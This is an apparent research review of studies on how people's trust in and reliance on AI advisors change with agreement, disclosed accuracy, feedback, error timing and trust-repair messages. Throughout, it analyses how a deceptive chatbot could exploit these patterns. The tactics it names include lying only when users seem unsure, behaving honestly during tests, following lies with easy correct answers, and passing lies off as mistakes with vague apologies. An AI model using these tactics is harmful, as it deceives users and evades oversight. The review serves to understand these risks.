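They could learn because agreement is a clue to accuracy. If a person is right with probability *a* and an independent advisor with probability *b*, then on a question with two possible answers they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

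$$\text{agreement rate} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

For someone who is right 70% of the time, this gives 62% agreement with the better advisors and 54% with the worse ones. The gap in agreement between two advisors is (2*a* − 1) times the difference in their accuracy. Agreement is therefore a stronger clue for people who are right more often, and it is no clue at all for someone who is right only half the time. In Pescetelli and Yeung's computer simulations, agents who were poor at the task had trouble telling good advisors from bad.

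This explains most of the difference from Jones and colleagues' result. Their students were right on 49% of all the questions and on exactly half of those chosen for discussion. The researchers arranged for every AI, truthful or not, to agree with the students on two of the first four questions, so the students could not identify a deceptive AI by counting agreements. They point out two further differences. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants, who also learned without feedback, received numerical estimates, and a wildly wrong number is easier to recognize than a wrong choice between two options. An AI that can talk may also explain away an answer that would otherwise look implausible.

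Everyday chatbot use is probably closer to Jones and colleagues' experiment in this respect, because people mostly ask about things they don't know. How often an advisor agrees with the user's own answers is also too weak a clue to expose one that rarely lies. On two-option questions, someone who is right 70% of the time would agree with a perfect advisor 70% of the time, and with an advisor that lies on one question in twenty 68% of the time. They would need well over a thousand decisions to have even a 50% chance of detecting that difference.

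Pescetelli and Yeung argue that people judge an advisor better than they would by simply counting agreements, because they give more weight to agreement on answers they feel sure about. If a person is certain of an answer and the advisor disagrees, she can tell that the advisor is wrong. But this method can mislead her, because it relies on the advisor forming its opinion independently.

In their second experiment, some advisors shared the participants' mistakes. One type agreed with participants 80% of the time but was right only 60% of the time, while another was right 80% of the time but agreed only 60% of the time. Without feedback, participants rated the advisors that agreed more often as more competent, whatever their accuracy. Accuracy still had a small effect on how much the advice influenced them. Jones and colleagues found the reverse. People's ratings reflected the advisor's errors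 but their reliance did not, so neither measure is consistently more sensitive.

In the third experiment, three advisors were equally accurate and agreed with people equally often overall, but differed in when they agreed. One tended to agree when people felt sure. Without feedback, people gave this advisor more weight than one whose agreement did not depend on their confidence. With feedback, they gave it less weight than either of the others, because it told them little they did not already believe.

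In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021), participants received AI advice while predicting whether people at real speed-dating events would want to meet again. In the first 20 cases, which pilot participants had felt sure about, the AI agreed with the majority opinion 40%, 70% or 100% of the time. Participants never learned how accurate the AI was, but they relied on it more in the next ten cases if it had agreed with them more often.

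A deceptive chatbot could take advantage of this even without feedback to help it plan. In 59% of Jones and colleagues' conversations, the participant opened by stating her own position. A chatbot that can detect how sure she is could agree when she sounds certain and lie only when she sounds unsure, so she would find it right about everything she knows.

### Telling people how accurate the advisor is

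People can also learn an advisor's overall accuracy from someone else. When Lu and Yin told participants that the AI had been right on 50% or 80% of the opening cases, participants relied on it more if the figure was higher, and its agreement with their own answers mostly stopped affecting their reliance.

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested such disclosure in a lie-detection task. They gave 545 Americans transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. Participants read five transcripts each and picked the honest contestant in each one. They then saw guesses that GPT-4 had made in advance and could replace their own with the AI's. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. Half the participants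 learned the AI's score before deciding whether to switch.

| AI's accuracy | Score disclosed | Share of answers switched to the AI's | Change in participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | −5 points |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | +0.4 points |
| 40% | No | 24% | −2 points |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | +2 points |
| 60% | No | 25% | About +10 points |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | About +10 points |

(The switching figures are shares of all answers, including those where the person and the AI already agreed, so they are lower than switch rates in other studies.)

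Without disclosure, people relied on the worst AI about as much as on the best. They expected all three AIs to get about three of the five right, which is another sign that reliance starts high. Using the worst AI made them significantly less accurate than they had been alone. Disclosure reduced how often they switched to the worst AI's advice by about a third and eliminated this loss of accuracy.

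The evidence that disclosure repaired the harm is weaker than the evidence that it changed behaviour. With the worst AI, participants who knew its score finished at 25% accuracy, and those who didn't finished at 26%. The uninformed group appears to have lost more because it started higher, at about 31% compared with 25%, and that initial difference was probably chance. With the AI that scored 40%, the informed group finished ahead, at 44% compared with 38%.

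Disclosing an advisor's accuracy would help less if the advisor is deceptive. Someone honest has to measure the accuracy, and an advisor that recognises the test could answer truthfully until it is over. People also can't tell from an average which answers are false. If they are told that an advisor is right 95% of the time, most of them have a good reason to follow it, including on the 5% of answers that are wrong.

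### Which everyday questions get a prompt answer

People test some AI advice by using it. A programmer who pastes in a chatbot's code soon sees whether it runs, and someone who asks how to change a phone setting finds out whether the answer works by trying it. Even then, people learn only about what they can observe. Code that runs may contain a security flaw that nobody notices for months.

Jones and colleagues think that prompt, clear feedback is probably the exception. They and Lu and Yin give examples of several ways in which it can fail:

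| Kind of question | What the person finds out |
|---|---|
| Diet, careers, long-term investments | The result comes late, often after months or years |
| Job applications, business decisions | The result depends on many things besides the advice |
| Whether a college should admit a student | Nothing about how a rejected student would have done |
| History, politics, disputes between people | Possibly nothing, because nobody settles the matter |

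A delay in finding out does harm even if people eventually discover every lie. Someone who asks ten questions a day and learns each result a month later will have asked about 300 before the first result arrives. If the advisor lies in one of every twenty answers, she will have received about 15 lies by then.

The college example suggests that false advice against acting is the least likely to count against an advisor, which a deceptive advisor could exploit. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone not to apply for a job, and she takes the advice, she never learns that she would have got it. If it wrongly encourages her to apply, she is more likely to find out that the advice was bad, though a rejection could have many other causes.

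People can also create feedback by looking answers up, but catching an advisor that rarely lies takes many checks. Suppose someone checks a random one in ten answers and always recognises a lie when she checks it. If the advisor lies on one decision in twenty, she will take an average of 200 decisions to catch a lie, and by then she will have left an average of nine others unchecked.

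## How the order and timing of errors change reliance

People may react differently to a false answer they notice at the start of a series than to one they notice near the end. In the Beta model, timing makes no lasting difference, because thirteen right answers and one wrong one produce the same final trust in any order. But people may give extra weight to early results for a long time (a first-impression effect), or to the latest results while older ones fade (a recency effect). Carryover is the influence of one decision or task on how a person treats the next, and it can occur even when the two have little to do with each other.

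If an advisor is accurate for a long time and then starts to deceive, people will keep relying on it for longer if first impressions matter most, but will turn away fairly quickly if recent answers matter more. The experiments on timing used errors, not lies. Their results probably apply to lies that people take for mistakes, but someone who decides that an advisor is dishonest may disregard its earlier accuracy.

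Research on how errors affect trust predates AI advice. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for three days and a pump failed on trials 26 and 40. Such studies established that failures lower trust more than successes raise it. Both pump failures came well into the series, so the experiment cannot be used to compare early failures with late ones.

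Later studies of AI advice began with advisors whose accuracy did not change. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was either accurate or inaccurate. Reliance did not decline over the 20 cases, and stated trust rose if the AI was accurate. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, used the same task and found both trust and reliance higher with the accurate AI. Only trust clearly grew with experience, however. Jones and colleagues also found limited evidence that reliance increased over their five conversations. A long accurate record may do more to preserve reliance after later errors than to raise it further.

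### A single error, early or late

In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (2024), Kahr and colleagues had 208 people evaluate each of 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice, which contained an error either early or late in the series. Trust fell significantly after the error in both situations and soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after an early error, and it recovered too. After a late error, people said they trusted the algorithm less but kept using its advice about as much as before.

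Kahr and colleagues suggest that people build up trust while a system performs well, which makes them more tolerant of an occasional error. This is plausible, but a significant drop in one group and a non-significant drop in the other do not by themselves show that the drops differed. Trust may also recover less fully after a longer spell of bad advice. Paderborn University's *AI study shows* describes an experiment in which trust did not return to its original level after the AI's advice improved again.

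Two earlier experiments with a predictive algorithm, reported in *When Algorithms Err* (2023), found a larger difference. A substantial error when people had just started using the algorithm reduced their reliance a lot, and the reduction persisted. An error after extended use reduced it less and only temporarily. These results disagree with Kahr and colleagues' about whether reliance recovers after an early error, but both papers found that a late error reduced reliance less than an early one.

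A user is vulnerable when her advisor starts lying after a long accurate period, because her reaction to the first lie she notices may be mild and brief. First impressions can also steer people toward the wrong advisor. A user could leave an honest advisor that makes a mistake on the first day for a deceptive one that waits before lying.

In *When Algorithms Err*, the timing of the error no longer had a significant effect when people had more control over how they used the predictions. One likely reason is that control makes early errors less damaging, since Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are much more willing to use an imperfect model when they can adjust its forecasts. If so, a chatbot's early lies may also reduce users' reliance less, because chatbot users nearly always have such control.

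### When the latest result counts most

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found what looks like the opposite pattern. They showed 364 people 14 images with an AI's classifications and asked them to act as military operators looking for security risks or as social media moderators protecting children. Some participants saw no mistakes. For the others, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point.

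Participants rated their trust once, from 1 to 5, after the final image. Trust averaged 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. It was lowest, at 2.72, when the last image contained a severe error, but averaged 3.35 when that image contained a mild one.

The timing of the rating explains much of the conflict with Kahr and colleagues' results. In Freel and colleagues' study, people who saw the error last rated the AI before they could see it do better. Kahr and colleagues also found that trust dropped after a late error, but their participants then saw more advice and their trust recovered. Kahr and colleagues found that reliance stayed steady after a late error, which Freel and colleagues could not have detected because they measured only trust.

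The evidence for a recency effect is also weaker than it appears from the averages. The most direct test compares a severe error on the first image with a severe error on the last image in the same setting, but Freel and colleagues do not list that comparison among their significant differences. Each difference they list is between a severe final error in the military setting and a milder error or no error.

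Recency would protect people from a run of lies much better than from isolated ones. Suppose an advisor gives 40 right answers, lies on half of the next ten decisions and then gives ten more right answers. Two people notice every lie, and both start with a trust of 0.5. One counts all results equally. The other moves her trust a fifth of the way toward 1 after each right answer and a fifth of the way toward 0 after each lie. Their average trust would be:

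| How the person weighs results | After 40 right answers | After ten more, half of them lies | After ten more right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Recent ones more | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

The person who favours recent results reacts far more strongly to the lies than the person who counts evenly, but after ten correct answers she trusts the advisor more. If she meets a single lie instead, her trust drops from 1.00 to 0.80, then recovers to 0.93 after five correct answers. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit recency by arranging an AI's outputs so that good ones come last. A deceptive advisor with any influence over what people ask could do much the same by following each lie with correct answers to a few easy questions.

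### Advisors that slowly improve or get worse

An advisor's accuracy may also drift, with no single error that stands out. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues studied this in two experiments published in *Human Factors* in 2024. In the first, 98 people judged 300 times whether a pattern of squares was mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was hard because the ratio was 51 to 49 and the pattern stayed on screen for just over a second. Before each judgment, an automated aid recommended an answer. For 53 people, its accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, by ten percentage points every 50 trials. For the other 45, it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants knew that the accuracy could vary, but they never learned the right answers. They rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every ten trials.

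When the aid got worse over time, trust rose slightly during the first 50 trials, in which every recommendation was right, and declined after a delay. When the aid improved, trust fell steadily over the 300 trials, even though the aid made no mistakes in the last 50.

Participants whose aid improved seem to have relied on it more even as their trust ratings kept falling. Their answers became more accurate as the aid did, which suggests that they were using its recommendations. This evidence is indirect because participants gave no answer before they saw the advice.

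Rittenberg and colleagues suspected that the aid's initial accuracy of 50%, no better than chance, had permanently damaged people's opinion of it. They ran a second experiment with 49 new people and an aid that started at 70%, reached 100% after 150 trials and stayed there. This time trust rose over the first 200 trials and then levelled off. A bad first impression is a reasonable but incomplete explanation. People were not randomly assigned to the two experiments, and during the first 50 trials those with the aid that started at 70% trusted it less than the others had trusted the one that started at 50%.

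The group whose aid got worse most closely resembles people whose accurate advisor turns deceptive. It is mildly encouraging that they lowered their trust without any feedback. But their aid ended up wrong half the time, while an advisor that starts lying on one decision in twenty loses only five percentage points of accuracy, which may be harder to notice.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, examined losses of about that size. Sixty people each worked through 12 scenarios in which an automated aid inspected smartphone screens for scratches. They first learned how reliable the aid was, usually over 60 trials, and then checked its results for another 100. They were to press a button as soon as they thought its reliability had dropped. It started at 75% or 90% and then stayed the same or fell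 by five or ten points without notice. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model give the chance that a typical participant had pressed the button by the end:

| Loss of accuracy | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

When the aid's reliability fell by five points, people were less likely to report a problem if it had started out more reliable. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good start leads people to dismiss the first extra errors as random. These people may not have been worse at noticing the change, because they also raised far fewer false alarms, and their rate of reporting differed more between no loss and a five-point loss (46 percentage points, against 37 for people whose aid started out less reliable). The good record made them less willing to report a problem on weak evidence,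 which is sensible if the aid is honest.

A deceptive advisor could still go unnoticed for some time. For the aid that started at 90% accuracy and lost five points, the modeled chance that a participant would report the decline after 40 trials was only 13%. By then, the decline had caused about two extra errors on average. These participants were checking every result and had been told to watch for a decline, so someone using a chatbot for work would probably take longer to notice one.

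### How one experience affects the next decision

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports carryover from one decision to the next. In two experiments, 1,511 people predicted how likely couples were to want another date after a speed-dating event, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Ten predictions counted towards their score. In half of the conditions, participants saw the real outcome before making the next prediction. Some also saw an explanation of how the AI worked or why it had made its prediction.

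Feedback increased the weight people gave to the AI's advice, and did so more reliably than explanations did. This makes sense because the AI was better than people at the task. But in an exploratory analysis of the order of events, people gave the AI's later advice significantly less weight after they had adopted its advice and their own first guess proved to be closer. They often moved away from what it recommended, which made their predictions worse. Ahn and colleagues measured trust only through this behaviour, so their results cannot show whether people's stated trust also changed.

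A lie that a person discovers can harm her later decisions as well as the one it caused her to get wrong, because she may then reject the advisor's true answers or even choose the opposite. An advisor designed to make her choose wrongly could exploit this by telling the truth right after she catches it lying.

Carryover also occurs between different kinds of task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI to find grammar errors, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, with ten trials of each in random order. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials. On each trial, people chose to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

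People carried some of their trust in the AI from one task to the next. Those who rated it ten points higher at the end of one task rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished the picture questions thinking the AI was right 90% of the time, instead of 60%, would begin trip planning with an estimate about 9 to 12 points higher, before seeing it plan a trip. In this way, a chatbot that is reliable on spelling and recipes can gain some trust on questions about medicine or money, where its answers are harder to check.

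Richardson and colleagues, cited by Biswas and colleagues, found that one algorithm's poor performance also made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. If lies have the same effect, people who catch one advisor deceiving them will rely less on honest advisors too.

Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten of its answers. One wrong answer should lower her estimate to about 64%, but with a change half that size, it would fall to about 67%.

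*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, shows that the average combines two different responses to feedback. 67% of the estimates did not change at all, and the rest moved by close to the Bayesian amount. Some people who left the slider alone may have changed their minds a little, and averaging only the estimates that changed inflates the size of the change. An estimate was more likely to change when the result was further from what the person expected. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, a study of people trying to spot deepfakes, also concludes that trust changes based on users' expectations.

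This partly offsets the tolerance that an advisor earns with a good record. After months of accurate advice, a lie is more surprising than one from a poor advisor, so a person who notices it is more likely to reconsider. The late errors in Kahr and colleagues' study fit both findings, since they lowered trust without significantly reducing reliance.

The other evidence on whether stated trust and reliance move together is mixed. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people were more likely to let the AI answer when they had just given it a higher estimate. *Adjust for Trust* reports that people under-rely on an AI's recommendations when their trust is low and over-rely when it is high. But in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) found a substantial gap between stated trust and behaviour, with people who said they trusted the AI not always letting it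 decide. Their 360 participants classified 20 mushrooms as edible or poisonous, or left the decision to the AI, and learned at once whether each answer was right.

### Studies that last days or weeks

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions take place in a single session, so they cannot show whether an effect persists. In *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025) followed 53 people through five sessions, with two days between sessions. In each session, participants looked for soldiers in 30 images. After making a first decision about an image, they saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. They received feedback the next day. One group received scores for themselves and the AI, another received six explained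 cases with the right answers, and a third saw only how they ranked.

The best model with 12 variables explained about 70% of the variation in trust after the first session. Without each person's initial trust rating, it explained only 52%, and no other variable made as much difference. People gave that rating before they saw the first image, so it reflected what they expected of the AI. It may also reflect habit, since people who like high numbers tend to choose them every time. How often people had followed the AI in the latest set of images added only about two percentage points to the variation explained, so this study offers little evidence that reliance and trust rose and fell together.

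*Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?* measured reliance outside the laboratory. In two studies, 427 people forecast exchange rates or maximum temperatures over nine days with inaccurate advice from an algorithm. Engineers used the algorithm less and less, and their trend differed significantly from that of the other participants. The others showed no clear decline, even though such forecasts are among the easiest kinds of advice to check, since anyone can look up yesterday's temperature.

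Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, completed in December 2025, covers the longest periods, with a delivery-planning experiment of four sessions over two weeks and interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Across all its studies, trust and reliance changed in different ways over time. Some early experiences anchored people's behaviour and led them to rely too much or too little for a while. As people grew familiar with an AI, they became more tolerant of its errors, which Kahr notes may not always be appropriate.

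The professionals came to trust their tool although they knew it was imperfect. Years of use can teach people which mistakes an honest tool tends to make, so they know where to check for errors and can reasonably tolerate its flaws. That knowledge would help less against a deceptive advisor, whose false answers need not resemble its usual mistakes.

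## Recovering trust after an error and after a lie

Participants in a study by Kahr and colleagues regained their trust in an algorithm soon after it made an error. A lie might do more lasting damage, because a person who discovers one learns about the advisor's intentions as well as its accuracy. Researchers call a breach of trust a competence violation when people attribute it to a lack of ability, and an integrity violation when they attribute it to dishonesty. Trust repair is what the advisor then says or does to restore trust. Most of the theory comes from studies of trust between people, and researchers later applied it to robots and AI systems.

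### A money game with and without lies

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, had 262 people, nearly all of student age, play seven rounds of a game with an unseen partner. In each round, participants could keep $6 or pass it to the partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The partner was fictitious and followed a script, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Participants learned what the partner had decided even in rounds when they kept their money.

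Half of them also received lies. A note before the first round said the partner would return $12, and a note before the second insisted that it would really happen this time. Before the third round, the partner sent an apology, a promise to return $9 every time, both, or neither. The average earnings in each group show how often people then passed the money:

| Message before round 3 | No lies, rounds 3–6 | No lies, long run | Lies, rounds 3–6 | Lies, long run |
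|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 89% | 36% | 52% |
| Apology | 62% | 92% | 39% | 58% |
| Promise | 86% | 90% | 47% | 60% |
| Both | 79% | 86% | 50% | 73% |

(The long-run figures are the researchers' projections of where passing would level off.)

If the partner had not lied, a few rounds of fair behaviour restored most of the trust without any message. The same behaviour restored much less after lies. A promise raised passing in the third round by 58 percentage points when the partner had not lied, but by only about 7 points when it had. The apology made no significant difference in either case.

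Among people who got no message, the lies made no difference to trust in the third round, just after the second betrayal. Over the next three rounds, the people who had been lied to regained trust more slowly than those who had not. An experiment that measures trust only once, right after a breach, could miss most of the damage that a lie does.

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers after deception, but this is a strong claim to base on four rounds of fair play and a projection. The projected gap of 37 points has a standard error of 17. The lies also persuaded more people to pass their money in the second round, so the deceived group lost more, and some of the lasting damage may come from the loss itself. Neither group saw an honest mistake, since a partner who keeps all the money is being selfish whether or not he lied about it. The experiment therefore shows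 how much further a lie damages trust when it accompanies a selfish act, and the gap between a lie and an innocent error could be larger.

The design made recovery too easy in one respect, because participants saw their partner behave well whether or not they took a risk. A person who stops consulting an advisor after a lie never sees its later correct answers, so she gets no new evidence that could change her mind.

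Lying paid at first. With no message before round 3, a partner who lied earned $12.92 per round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.30 for one who did not. Over the next four rounds, the liar earned $3.31 per round and the other $5.20. Based on projected long-run earnings, the liar would still be slightly ahead after six rounds but behind after seven. However, this partner's lies were discovered within minutes, and a lie that stays hidden does not reduce later earnings in this way.

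### Why people forgive incompetence more easily than dishonesty

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) give a reason why errors and lies should affect trust differently. People assume that only a competent person can perform well but that even competent people sometimes perform badly, so they give one success more weight than one failure. The reverse is true when they judge honesty. They assume that a dishonest person may behave honestly when it is convenient but that an honest person never cheats, so a single dishonest act, such as embezzlement, outweighs years of honest behavior.

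If people judge an AI advisor this way, one lie that they recognise as a lie should outweigh the nineteen true answers around it. This supports the view that experience protects people and goes further than the Beta model, in which each new success offsets part of an earlier failure.

The same reasoning predicts when an apology will work. Someone who apologises admits guilt and signals that they will do better. This works after a competence violation because the admission does little harm and the promise to improve is believable. After an integrity violation, the admission is damning, and later good behaviour cannot fully offset it. Denial might then work better because it leaves some doubt about whether the person did it.

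Kim and colleagues tested this with 200 students who played a manager hiring a tax accountant. In a filmed interview, the recruiter mentioned a rumour that the applicant had understated a client's income on a tax return. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. The applicant then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. In a second study, 444 students also read an official finding that she was guilty or innocent. These are the average ratings from 1 to 7 in the first study and in the guilty half of the second:

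| Accusation and reply | Integrity, truth unknown | Would hire, truth unknown | Integrity, found guilty | Would hire, found guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge, apology | 5.32 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| Lack of knowledge, denial | 4.27 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Deliberate, apology | 2.73 | 3.57 | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Deliberate, denial | 4.39 | 4.45 | 2.72 | 2.82 |

While the truth of the accusation was unknown, apology worked better for the competence violation and denial for the integrity violation. Neither fully undid the damage to the job candidate's chances of being hired. In a pilot study, students had rated their willingness to hire her at about 5 before they heard the accusation. According to Fuoli et al., experiments on trust between people have consistently found that denial works better than apology after integrity violations.

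In a study by Kim and colleagues, students who had learned that a job applicant was guilty were 1.25 points less willing to hire her if she had falsely denied acting deliberately than if she had admitted it. Their ratings of her integrity were similar, at 2.72 after the denial and 2.63 after the admission. Kim and colleagues warn that people hardly punish a false denial of dishonesty. But hiring is closer to reliance than a rating of character is, so an advisor caught in a false denial may lose more reliance than the integrity ratings suggest.

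After an apology and a guilty finding, students were nearly as willing to hire the applicant who had cheated as the one who had not known the rules (4.07 against 4.21 in the hiring column). This goes against the idea that dishonesty is always much harder to forgive. However, the official finding cited "evidence of malfeasance" in both cases, which weakens the comparison because it may have made the lack of knowledge look like cheating too.

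In every case, the act was a tax return that understated income. Which reply worked depended on why people thought it had happened.

*How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery* reports that people who believe moral character can change are more likely to trust someone again after an apology and good behaviour. A short message shifted people toward either belief. People can think an AI system is able to change without believing in moral growth, because its developers can replace the model behind it.

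### A robot that lied to a driver

Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023), in *Lying About Lying*, studied how a robot might recover after deceiving someone. As Nanowerk (2023) reports, 341 people took part online and 20 in person. They drove a friend to hospital in a simulated car, and a robot assistant told them that it had detected police ahead and that they should keep to the speed limit. On arrival, they learned that there had been no police, and the robot gave one of the five replies that Progressive Charlestown's *Forgive or forget* (2023) describes:

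| Reply | Admits the deception |
|---|---|
| A plain apology for deceiving the driver | Yes |
| An emotional apology that asks for forgiveness | Yes |
| An apology explaining that it lied so that an upset driver would slow down | Yes |
| "I am sorry", with nothing more | No |
| No apology, only a statement that the driver has arrived | No |

None of the replies fully restored trust, but the bare "I am sorry" restored the most. Among the replies that admitted the lie, the one that explained it worked best. Rogers and colleagues suggest that people assume false information from a robot is a system error unless told otherwise, and that a vague apology leaves that assumption in place.

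This is close to a direct comparison between a discovered lie and an apparent error, since every driver heard the same false warning and the replies differed in whether they revealed the intention behind it. However, the robot lied only once, and for the driver's good. An advisor that lied for its operator's profit would have a much less sympathetic explanation.

### What an advisor can say after a failure

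*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes four common replies and how each might work. The examples come from the University of Michigan School of Information's description of a box-loading experiment. The last row shows a newer strategy from research on AI advice.

| Strategy | How it might restore trust | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Encourages forgiveness | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" |
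| Denial | Misinforms the person about who was to blame | "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong" |
| Explanation | Informs the person about the cause | "I see that was the wrong serial number" |
| Promise | Moves attention from past to future behaviour | A commitment to do better |
| Announced model update | Suggests that the cause of the errors is gone | A message that the system now runs on an improved model |

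*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) compared all of these except explanation. Half of the 300 participants judged an AI's labels for shapes, and the other half judged its labels for animals. Familiar items, such as a rectangle or a dog, alternated with unfamiliar ones, such as an invented shape called a "scleratice" or a wild goat called a markhor. Nobody told participants the right answers, so they could recognise errors only on items they knew.

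The AI was right on 80% of the first ten items, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, it gave one of the four repair messages or none. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each set. It fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals after the bad set. The statistical comparisons imply these differences in final trust, relative to people who got no message:

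| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The announced update clearly worked better than saying nothing, and it left trust higher than before the errors. Pareek and colleagues also call the apology effective, but they list a significant advantage for it only over denial, so it may have worked little better than silence. Some participants found it hard to believe that a machine felt regret, and others doubted that an AI's promise meant anything.

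Denial failed because people could see the mistakes. One participant wrote that insisting on its accuracy made the AI "appear deceptive". Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, in *Would You Trust Me Now*, likewise found that a robot's denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation, after both competence and integrity violations. Denial's advantage in the accountant study may therefore depend on real doubt about what happened, and checking an advisor's answer removes that doubt.

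The AI in Pareek and colleagues' experiment was simulated, and its "update" was only a message and a six-second pause. Everyone then saw the same 80% accuracy, whichever message they had read. The AI was equally accurate at the start and the end, so its performance did not justify the rise in trust above the original level. The message also made one participant less suspicious that the AI was giving wrong answers on purpose. Pareek and colleagues compared the messages only by trust ratings, so their results do not show how much the update changed people's reliance.

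Explanations can also help, although the benefit may take time to appear. In Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that once refused to come when called. It told half of them only that it was busy. It told the others that it had to help someone out of the building first. Trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell at first by a similar amount in both groups:

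| What the robot said | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it was busy | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| That someone needed help to evacuate | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation was true, but the players could not have known this because the game did not tell them about the evacuee the robot was helping. A robot that had invented the evacuee could presumably have regained as much trust.

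How well an explanation repairs trust also depends on its content. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions. The robot repaired trust best when it blamed outside factors and least when it attributed the failure to its own integrity. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites evidence that specific explanations work better than generic ones. A language model can produce a detailed excuse as easily as a vague one, whether or not the excuse is true.

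Whether a message restores trust can depend on when it is given. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 people, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) tested apologies, promises and extra reasons for trust from a robot that had made a mistake. Each could restore trust if it came when the robot next asked the person to follow it, but not straight after the mistake. A chatbot could use the same timing by adding a reassurance to its next important recommendation.

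### When the failures continue

A deceptive advisor benefits most from a repair message that works more than once. Esterwood and Robert tested repeated trust repair with a virtual robot that brought boxes for a person to check and sometimes brought the wrong one. In the research that Esterwood summarises, no strategy fully restored people's belief in the robot's ability or integrity after three such failures. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well by that point, and denials were consistently the least effective.

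In a related experiment that measured trust after each of the three failures, the messages had a significant effect only after the second. The reason is unclear. People's attitudes towards robots also affected how well promises worked, but not how well the other strategies did. The failures were picking errors that slowed the team down and lost it points, so the results show the limits of repairing trust after apparent incompetence. Trust would probably be harder to repair after a series of recognised lies, but the experiments did not test this.

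Seeming human may not help an advisor regain trust. In the first study of the series, with 164 people, participants rated a human-like robot lower for integrity than a machine-like one after apologies, denials and promises. People might judge chatbots the same way because they talk much like humans, though a chatbot is very different from the virtual warehouse robot in the study.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites a finding that trust fell further when a robot promised to improve and then failed again than when it had said nothing. The false promises in the money game did similar harm. People can check a promise against later behaviour if they notice the next failure.

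People also become less willing to try again as failures accumulate. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot apologised after making errors on construction-style tasks. After one failure, 90% of users would try again, and after two, 63% would. The apologies improved how people felt about the robot more than they restored belief in its reliability.

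### Passing a lie off as a mistake

Trust recovers more easily after a lie if people mistake the lie for an error, and Jones and colleagues found that people often cannot tell the difference. An honest advisor that admits it misled someone may lose more trust than a dishonest one that only apologizes. Developers who train a system to keep users' trust after failures could therefore unintentionally teach it to avoid such admissions.

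A lie can pass for an honest mistake, and messages meant to repair trust make the two harder to tell apart by supplying an innocent cause. A chatbot that recommended a poor investment can say it relied on outdated figures. Even if the user confirms that the figures were outdated, she cannot easily check whether they were the reason for the recommendation.

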